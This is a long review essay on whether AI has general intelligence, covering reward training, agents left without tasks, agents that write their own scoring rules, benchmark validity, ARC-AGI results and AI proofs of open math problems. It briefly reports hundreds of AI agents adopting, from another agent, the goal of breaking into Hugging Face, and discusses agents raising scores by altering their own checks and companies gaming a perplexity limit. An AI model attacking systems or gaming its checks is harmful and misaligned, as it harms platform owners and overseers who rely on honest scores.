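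It remains uncertain whether reward can produce a new strategy rather than a new combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training raised a model's score on polygon rotation problems by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but scores stayed close to zero in most tests that required a different method from the one it had practised. But *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a 100% success rate on one family of tasks after reward training in stages, and presents this as evidence that models can discover new procedures.

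The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one also fails on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the chance becomes 13%. Each step was already well within the base model's ability, but nobody would ever have obtained the proof from it. Likewise, an untrained copy of AlphaZero gives some probability to every move in AlphaZero's best games, but nobody would say that it can already play them. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct answer, so they consider only practical numbers of attempts.

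Roitblat's claim that reward only selects among existing candidates is therefore close to the truth for short problems and models of this size. The claim is much less damaging than it sounds, because selecting well at every step can make a practically impossible task feasible. Reward contributes this selection when it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but the steps themselves came mostly from earlier training or from a teacher.

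### Models with nothing to do

Unlike all these experiments, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave the models no problem to solve. Szeider ran six models from four companies three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and in every cycle the model read a prompt that included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want." The model could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Its final text in one cycle became part of its input in the next.

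| What the model did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out projects | 7 | All runs of GPT-5 and o3, one of Grok 4 |
| Ran experiments on itself | 4 | Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4, one each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | All runs of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 |

In one project, o3 began by reviewing what it knew about ant colonies, whose scent trails have inspired search algorithms. It then proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four bugs without being able to run the code. In one experiment, Gemini predicted that its next action would be to message the operator, but it consulted its notes instead. A run of Claude Opus began with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same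 ship after all its planks are replaced.

Szeider emphasises how consistent some models were, but the settings made consistency likely. Temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, was low in every run, between 0 and 0.2. The prompt also steered the model by describing it as an agent for "continuous exploration" and telling it to choose actively what to explore. Since the model could only write, save notes and send messages, it had little to do except plan and reflect. Szeider attributes the patterns to training and does not claim that the models are conscious.

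In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, read and write files and run code, and instructed it to propose a task when no user gave it one. Over many runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs to recognise perfect numbers and squares. It did these tasks well, but as Nachkov and colleagues point out, they are all common in training data. A system trained to continue text in a likely way will tend to propose tasks that are common in that text.

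The model also repeated itself, often because it had not noted that a task was finished. When a user asked for something more novel, it complied in the next run but did not save the advice, so the effect soon wore off. Gershman's hypothetical agent would have lost interest in prime checkers once it could write them reliably. The Qwen model had no such mechanism, because its weights stayed the same and only its notes could change what it did next. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. Nachkov and colleagues think training could teach a model to choose better tasks, which seems plausible, but the designer of that training would have to decide what makes a task good.

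### Agents that write their own scoring rule

Some recent agents do part of that work. For many office tasks there is no simple test of success, and Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, describe a system that builds one. Suppose the task is to write a weekly report, and a draft gives a completion rate of 92% although the figures in the source file work out at 78%. A quick check that the report exists would miss this. The system proceeds as follows:

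1. Language models read the task and a few first attempts, then list what a good result needs. Some items are strict requirements and others are matters of quality.
2. The system turns each item into a check, such as recalculating the completion rate from the source file.
3. It tests the checks on examples that should pass, examples that should fail and borderline cases. It accepts a repair only if the repair fixes a mistake and the checks still get right every example they got right before.
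4. It freezes the checks and uses them to revise the work and choose among several versions.

The scoring rule is frozen because an agent that could change it while working might raise its score without improving the report. On two benchmarks, the system's checks did not reverse the official ranking for 82.3% and 80.5% of pairs of attempts, compared with about half for random guesses. The share of tasks that the agent completed successfully in all three attempts rose from 45% to 54% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the other. Average scores rose by 1.2 and 2.0 points out of 100, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

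This partly meets Roitblat's demand that a general intelligence create its own ways of judging success. The agent works out what makes a weekly report good, which a designer would otherwise have to specify, but a person still asks for the report. Language models also supply the labels for the test examples, and Feng and colleagues did not measure how accurate those labels are. They also did not train the agent on the rewards it had built, so it is unknown whether it would learn to exploit gaps in those rewards.

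### Borrowed goals

A machine can also get its goal from another machine. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that this goal came from another AI agent, not a person.

Models without a task may borrow their goals from human writing. Prime checkers are standard programming exercises, and people have written a lot about the ship of Theseus and about what a thinking machine might wonder about itself. But the models' goals also depended on their own earlier work. The topic of ants came from o3's training, but o3 took its plan to test negative pheromones from the notes it had made in earlier cycles. By Gershman's definition, such a goal is at least partly self-generated, because a copy of the model with different notes would have had a different goal.

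The two readings are compatible, and the evidence for borrowing is stronger. Ten cycles are too few to separate them well. An experimenter could give copies of one model different notes and follow the copies for hundreds of cycles. If the copies kept returning to the same few subjects, their training would explain most of their choices. If they chose increasingly different subjects, in ways their notes explained, their own histories would matter more.

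People also take goals from others. In Chu and Schulz's experiments, an adult suggested the game before the children made it harder. A girl who takes up chess because her brother plays has taken the goal from him and the game from strangers, but she still wants to win. So the fact that a system's goal came from others doesn't show that the goal isn't its own.

The girl and the models differ more clearly in what happens after they borrow a goal. The girl may find that she loves chess or that it bores her, and practice will change both her skill and what she wants next. She also has needs that nobody taught her, and these influence which of the goals around her she takes up. The models in these two studies had fixed weights, and they lost nothing by dropping a project. Continual learning could remove the difference due to fixed weights, so it is not a difference in kind. Having nothing to lose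 is a more fundamental difference if Rafiee and Sutton are right that an organism's standards matter to it because it can die.

Even so, the models had inclinations from the start. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs, and Szeider suggests that training gave these models a strong bias towards completing tasks. This bias influences which goals they adopt, much as inborn needs do in a child, but it comes from training that companies designed to make the models useful to others.

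## What benchmark scores can show about general intelligence

Companies that train language models to complete tasks usually use benchmarks to check whether the training has worked. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. It can act as an objective even if no system trains on it, because researchers keep the methods that raise the score and drop the ones that don't, much as gradient descent keeps the changes to a network that lower its loss.

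### When a score becomes a field's objective

Researchers and companies have strong incentives to raise benchmark scores. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that a large gain over the previous best score can get a paper into a prestigious conference. Companies almost always announce a new system with its benchmark results, and they usually pick benchmarks on which it beats its competitors.

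When many programs compete, the top score can overstate the winner's ability even if nobody cheats. Suppose 1,000 teams each enter a program that has an independent 50% chance of answering each of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly. Most programs will score between 40 and 60, but the luckiest will probably get about 66. On 100 new questions, that program will score about 50. Real contests can be larger. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) counts 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams in two related competitions. Retesting the leaders on unused questions would expose the luck, and a statistical test would at least show how much of a lead could be due to chance. But Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

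Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Hospitals rewarded for shorter stays, for example, may send patients home too early. The classic case in AI is chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Engineers later built programs that beat every human player but can do nothing else. Skill at chess had been a reasonable sign of wider ability in people because they have to learn the game with memory, analysis and other abilities that are useful elsewhere. An engineer who knows in advance that the task is chess can build a program that plays well without these wider abilities.

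Bean and colleagues studied construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can have construct validity for people but not for machines. Roitblat gives the example of vocabulary, which early intelligence tests used because children with larger vocabularies tended to do better at other things too. A language model's designer chooses its vocabulary, so the size of that vocabulary doesn't indicate the model's other abilities. Practice causes a similar problem. Twenty hours of practice raises a student's score on the SAT, an American college entrance test, by 115 points, and language models train on far more practice material than any student could remember.

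### From a score to a method

Roitblat objects that success on a test does not reveal the method used, and this would be true even if no system had been built to do well on the test. In one of Roitblat's examples, two opposite corners, both red, are cut from a 64-square checkerboard, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. One program might try every arrangement (a full board has more than 12 million) and report that none works. Another might use the fact that each domino covers one red square and one black one, so 31 dominoes cannot cover 30 red squares and 32 black ones. A third might retrieve a published answer. All three would answer "no" and get the same score.

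Two further questions would distinguish the programs. On a much larger board with the same corners missing, the first program would run for an impractically long time, while the second would answer as quickly as before. If the ordinary board were instead missing one red square and one black square, dominoes could cover the rest, and a program that had only memorised "no" would be wrong. The score still doesn't prove which method a program uses, but the pattern of successes and failures across well-chosen questions is good evidence.

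Probability theory can show how good a benchmark score is as evidence of general intelligence. For example, a system that answers five questions correctly might be using a general method that gets 90% of questions right, old or new, or it might have memorised the published answers and get only 10% of new questions right.

| Questions | Chance of five right answers with the general method | Chance with memorised answers |
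|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 1 |
| New | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 |

Five right answers favour the general method by about 59,000 to 1 if the questions are new, but slightly favour memorisation if the questions were already published. After five right answers to new questions, a sceptic who had thought memorisation a thousand times more likely would have to think the general method about 59 times more likely. This reasoning does not commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because it takes into account how unlikely the right answers would be if the system had only memorised. It does depend on considering the right rival explanations, since a system that had practised on a million very similar questions might also do well on new ones.

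Testing models on new questions has revealed memorisation. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

Altered questions can reveal a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the right answer but has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Mitchell describes a network from a 2018 paper that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a ruler appears in 450 of 500 malignant cases and 50 of 500 benign ones. A program that looked only for rulers would be right 90% of the time. If someone cropped the rulers out, it would call every lesion benign and be right 50%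 of the time, whereas a program that examined the lesions would do as well as before.

Such a test rules out only the shortcut the experimenter thought of, and a drop in the score can have other causes. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is still 190. Several models did much worse on problems like this, which suggests that they had relied partly on the usual form of such problems, in which every number matters. But schoolchildren might make the same mistake, so researchers would need to test people too before treating it as a failure peculiar to machines. Mitchell notes that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design controls of this kind, and that AI researchers have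 generally not adopted them.

The third source of evidence is the system itself. Researchers had to change the weights of the two networks that drew identical skulls to tell them apart, and looking inside the Othello network showed that it tracked the board partly through many narrow rules.

### Skill, and how efficiently a system gains it

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 with the lesson of chess in mind. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can always raise it with more data, more computing power or more of their own work. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill level, the one that needed less experience and fewer resources is more intelligent.

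Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the second grid follows from the first by some rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an example Hackett describes, the first grid contains scattered pink squares. The second keeps them all and adds a yellow square wherever three pink ones form an L, completing a two-by-two block. The rules draw on knowledge people have very early in life, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

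Roitblat replies that people could still do the reasoning in advance. A program could generate every possible grid, human workers could label each one with the rule it might illustrate, and a model would then only have to report the labels. There are too many possible grids to do this literally. A three-by-three grid with ten colours has a billion possible patterns, which would take one person 32 years to label at one per second, and ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30. A milder version is practical without human workers, because a model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the solutions that work.

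The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the ARC benchmark, believes that models have been trained on ARC data. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses these codes for its colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC data. This does not show that it had memorised the answer, but it makes its score weaker evidence of efficient learning than Chollet intended.

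The table below lists the main results so far. The rows are only roughly comparable, because competition entries had to run offline with limited computing power and the hidden puzzles differed between contests.

| Date and system | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, competition winner | About 20% | | |
| 2024, competition winner | 53.5% | | |
| December 2024, OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% | | |
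| 2025, competition winner | | 24% | |
| March 2026, best public model | | | 0.5% |
| September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | | | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% or 100% |
| 2026, competition winners | | 91.25% | 72.56% |

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. The 2024 winners, a team called the ARChitects, trained a language model on a large number of invented puzzles. For each test puzzle, their system made many variants of the examples and trained the model on them before answering. Hackett points out that the system then discarded what it had learned, so it gained nothing for the next puzzle. When the second version of the benchmark appeared in 2025, with rules that combined several steps, the same method scored only 16.5%. The winners that year modified the method and relied on more and better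 invented puzzles. Hackett argues that their system was probably less intelligent than the 2024 winner by Chollet's definition, because it needed more data. OpenAI's o3 cost $456,000 at retail prices for 100 puzzles, or $4,560 for a puzzle that takes a person about 30 seconds.

These results support Hackett's complaint that new puzzles do not turn a test of skill into a test of efficiency, but they do not rule out real improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models that answered without reasoning at length first still did badly on the first version of the benchmark in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training data. Reasoning models were the first to do well, so the benchmark had detected a real difference between two kinds of system.

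### A game without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

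*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one of the public games, FT09. Small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to discover this rule by clicking and watching what changes, though someone who already knew it could start solving at once. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

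The score now includes a measure of efficiency. If a good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a* actions, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches the person on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and never finishes the last. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 32%.

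*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program entered in a preview contest before the benchmark's release. The program did no learning. It kept a map of the situations it had reached and worked through the actions it had not yet tried. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels and came third, far ahead of the leading language models. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that a player understands the game, but completing it in as few moves as a person is much better evidence, because a search has to use moves to explore.

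The efficiency measure counts only actions in the game. It leaves out how much computation a model does between moves, as well as the data and computing power used to train it, so it is much narrower than Chollet's definition. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person can solve every game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it.

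At the release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. The report also said that reasoning models could automate work only in fields that their training covered well and where answers could be checked exactly, and that this suggested their reasoning was tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% on hidden games. By November, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic had scored 99.09% and 97.72%.

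Part of the early failure came mostly from the harness, not from the models' reasoning. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers, which tools it can use and how often it is called. The foundation had tested models with a very simple one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got beyond the first level on the official leaderboard, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. So a score, whether low or high, does not show why a model failed or succeeded.

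A harness can also contain the answer. In one variant of a game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built while studying some of the public games. In another game it scored 0% with or without that harness. Roitblat's claim about credit is plainly right here, because the researchers' strategy raised the score in one game and did not carry over to the other. In a response to OpenAI quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. This distinction seems sensible, but the gap between harnesses remains large. With the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, GPT-6.2 scores 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

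There is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra worked out how unfamiliar games behave and planned with what it had learned. The hidden games were designed to differ from the 25 public ones, which makes memorised solutions unlikely. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which rules out anything like Rudakov and colleagues' search. It also wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. OpenAI may have trained it on many invented games of the same general kind, and nobody outside the company can check. Such training would reduce its efficiency in Chollet's full sense, but the ability would still have carried over to games its developers had not seen.

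### Finding a goal and forming one

*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and says that the player must decide what to aim for partly from its own "intrinsic drive". This claims too much, because the prompt that the foundation gives every model includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." The player has to discover what counts as winning, which the designer has already decided. The game confirms a correct guess by moving on to the next level. Legg and Hutter's measure similarly requires an agent to find out what an unfamiliar environment rewards. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) uses the more accurate phrase "goal acquisition".

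Finding a hidden goal is still an important ability, one that Roitblat's account of well-structured problems leaves to people. A new employee, for example, often has to work out what a manager really wants. But the scoring rule would penalize a player for forming a goal of its own. The children described earlier followed a spiral to a box of stickers when they could have walked straight there. If the direct route took 5 steps and the spiral took 25, a child who chose the spiral would score (5/25)², or 4%. An examiner who fixes the criterion in advance can measure how well a system finds or meets it, but not whether the system would have thought of a better one.

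Hackett goes further and argues that the whole series encodes Chollet's research agenda. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, designs puzzles meant to require it, and offers prizes to people who build systems that can do this. Hackett accepts that intelligence tests can work for people, because nobody designs a person to pass them. Hackett calls these tests probes, or indirect signs of a wider ability, and they stop working when engineers turn them into targets. Developers who know what a benchmark's tasks will be like can prepare for them without building anything intelligent, but if they know nothing about the tasks, Hackett says, no developer could reasonably build a system to pass.

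The hidden games are a partial answer, because developers knew the format and had 25 examples but did not know the rules of the games on which the foundation tested their models. The official leaderboard is also for general-purpose models, which companies sell for programming, research and office work and did not build mainly to play these games. For such a model, the games come fairly close to being a probe in Hackett's sense. The results of late 2026 count against the second half of the dilemma, since several companies' models got nearly everything right on games whose details their developers could not have guessed.

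The first half has more force. The foundation aims for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so AI's low score at the release of each version partly reflects how the foundation chose the tasks. Someone who collected tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people could make people look equally deficient. The foundation is open about this and says it wants to measure whatever gap remains. Faisal reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will aim at an "invention gap", with tasks that call for new ideas. Choosing a gap to measure expresses a view about what matters, as Hackett says, but that is true of every test. The choice would be objectionable if success on the test predicted nothing else.

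Hackett's deeper objection is that training by reward is like breeding animals, in that the breeder's goals replace the animal's. On this view, calling the result intelligent is like calling the fattest pigs the cleverest. The comparison works for a trait such as weight, which the breeder selects directly, but it works less well for success at unfamiliar games, because the breeder does not know what the animal will have to do. Hackett replies that this is only like breeding dogs that can learn tricks. That may be so, but if a dog could learn any trick as quickly as a person, it would be strange to deny it intelligence because a breeder had wanted it to learn.

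### Perplexity as a limit

A training objective can also become a public measure of ability. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

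Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. It does not require experts to write questions or mark answers, it changes smoothly, and it does not hit a ceiling as ARC-AGI has. It also covers everything people write about, so it is harder to argue that it reflects one researcher's agenda.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity can miss gains in capability because companies now reward models for correct answers, which can greatly improve their mathematics but isn't designed to improve their prediction of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warned, and their models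 could become more capable without coming any closer to the limit.

A limit on perplexity gives a company a reason to make its model's perplexity look worse than it is. Suppose a model chooses among 100,000 words. Its makers could average each probability with 1/100,000, so that a word with a probability of 0.5 would now have one of just over 0.25. The perplexity would almost double, but the ranking of the words would not change, so a system that always picks the most probable word would write exactly what it wrote before. An inspector with full access to the model could detect this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

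Goodhart's law applies here in an unusual direction, because companies normally want better scores but under this proposal would want worse ones. That makes perplexity a poor choice as the only measure in an agreement, but it could still be useful as one measure among several, particularly for comparing models that have had only the first stage of training.

### Does AI already have general intelligence?

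In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published an argument that it does, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. As Johnson summarises it for the university, they do not look for one decisive test. They propose three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

- **Turing-test level.** Basic literacy and adequate conversation.
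- **Expert level.** Gold medals at olympiads, problem solving at the level of a PhD in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level.** Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

Leading language models, they argue, already meet the first two. Requiring the third would be unfair, since most people would fail it and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. (AI solutions to famous open problems later in the year bear on that tier as well.)

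"Statistical approximation is not general intelligence", a reply in *Nature*, makes the main objection, that a model can produce the outputs of intelligence without having it, by reproducing the statistical patterns of human language. Critics also object to comparing people and models as if both were black boxes. They argue that we have to judge people by their behaviour because we do not fully understand how minds work, and that our idea of intelligence comes from people in the first place. Language models are different, in their view, because engineers built them and know that they work by predicting text.

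The warning about black boxes is fair. A person who passes a bar exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, because human abilities tend to go together, but it takes separate evidence to show that the same is true of a model. The objection in the title, however, makes the reverse of the mistake Roitblat warns about. It infers a model's method from its training objective, which doesn't reveal the method any more than success does. "Statistical approximation" describes the training and leaves open what the model learned from it. Nobody could have told from the Othello network's objective that it would keep track of the board. Engineers know how they adjusted a model's weights, but it takes further research to find out what the weights do.

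Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks make the stronger case on this point, provided that the tests are new and varied enough to rule out the obvious shortcuts. However, their tiers measure little of the ability to choose problems, since somebody else sets both the olympiad problems and the PhD-level questions. One could therefore reasonably conclude that models have general intelligence by the standard of the second tier but not by Roitblat's.

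### Strange intelligence

Both sides of the exchange ask whether AI has reached a certain level of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence falls on a single scale. They define it as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them.

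Suppose a person scores 60 on written problems and 80 on tasks with unfamiliar physical objects, while a model scores 90 and 30. If both kinds of task count equally, the person leads by 70 to 60. If written problems count for three-quarters of the total, the model leads by 75 to 65. The ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. Legg and Hutter's measure had the same problem, since a change of programming language altered its ranking of agents. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people, too, depend on a narrow range of environments. Most of our plans would fail in the deep sea, and we are very poor at echolocation compared with dolphins.

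The choice of weights matters less when one system is better at everything, because that system ranks first under any weights. A particular purpose can also settle the choice. An employer who needs a translator, for example, has no reason to care about echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rule out only a ranking of general intelligence that holds for all purposes.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman performance with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Their main example is image classifiers, which can give an absurd label after a change too small for people to see. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, although critics have taken such errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. People fall for optical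 illusions, which might look as absurd to a being that did not, and we do not conclude that people lack general intelligence. One strange failure is therefore weak evidence against general intelligence, and by the same reasoning a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence for it.

Mitchell describes the same unevenness as "jagged intelligence", but sees it more as a fault. When people do well at one task, we can often predict that they will do well at similar ones, but with AI we often can't. The ARC-AGI leaderboard supports this. On the first version, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5%, only 2 points behind GPT-6.2, so the two models look nearly equal. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the second version but only 2.55% on the third. Differences between harnesses may account for some of the gap between the two models on the third version, but GPT-6.2 scores 70.3% even with the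 standard harness.

Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is now hard to defend as a general statement, because GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median tester. It may still be true of other kinds of task. Because models' abilities are jagged, it is risky to use results from small, turn-based games with a definite end to predict how well a model would run a business, or to use a failure at business to predict its results in the games.

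Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Hackett that an AI system's goals come from its makers and not from any need of its own. They see this as another way in which its intelligence is strange, while Hackett sees it as a reason not to call the system intelligent. More benchmark results will not settle this disagreement, because a benchmark sets every system's goal before scoring it.

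## AI in mathematics and research: solving problems and choosing them

Open problems in mathematics avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knows. They are also relevant to a prediction that Roitblat made in 2025 about insight problems, in which no series of steps leads steadily towards the answer. Until the solver sees such a problem in the right way, every attempt is wrong, and nothing shows which attempts come closest. Roitblat borrows a comparison from Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who imagined someone looking for a diamond in a huge dark room. The searcher can keep feeling around on the floor, or stop and look for the light switch.

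Roitblat wrote that language models could repeat insights that people had already published, but could not solve "insight problems for which there is no known answer". Roitblat also wrote that they could not switch between two approaches unless their designers had built in both. The paper is about foreseeable models as well as current ones, so we can fairly test the prediction on later models.

### The prediction fails

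In 2025, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that mathematicians had never learned anything interesting from an AI system. In July 2026, a Claude model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and Buzzard told Fortune (2026), "It is a big day."

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

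AI companies may publicise whichever famous problems happen to suit their models, so the blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Roitblat's prediction was wrong. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows this most clearly, because it depended on finding a new way to see the problem.

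### A substitute for repeated zeros

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it sets the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes below a given number can stray from the expected count. Roughly, the error never grows much faster than the square root of that number. For a million, the square root is 1,000, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628 primes, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

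Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 12, it has at most 12 zeros, so the equation has at most 12 solutions. But if every solution is a triple zero, each one counts three times toward the 12, so there are at most four solutions. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the limit tight enough to be useful.

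Mathematicians check whether a zero is repeated by taking derivatives. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero at x = 2, and so are its first and second derivatives. But primes are whole numbers, and nobody knew how to differentiate a whole number in a helpful way. As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude used a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift served in place of extra multiplicity. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expects this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but adds, "what else could it be?" In the standard form of Stepanov's argument, the multiplicity is also about the square root of the size of the number system.

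This is much like finding the light switch. The primes look nothing like a triple zero until someone finds a substitute for multiplicity. Mathematicians can then use a known strategy.

### Could it be something less than insight?

A defender of Roitblat could credit Alpöge with the insight, because he had planned since his student days to work on the problem, brought together the two ideas behind the approach, and steered the work towards the right analogy. But Alpöge also writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has little mastery of part of the mathematics involved, so he could not have supplied all the ideas himself.

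In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow at most five such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post that it was a general model with no special training for mathematics and had worked without human input.

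The Decoder reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture. The method therefore meets a standard that Roitblat's own paper suggests, that an insight should apply to more than one problem. The insight about colours that solves the checkerboard problem also settles many other tiling problems.

Trying every possibility cannot explain the October results either. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If a proof filled 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens would cover only 20,000 candidates, while choosing each token blindly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Blind search is better suited to finding counterexamples, since a single one disproves a claim, but only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples.

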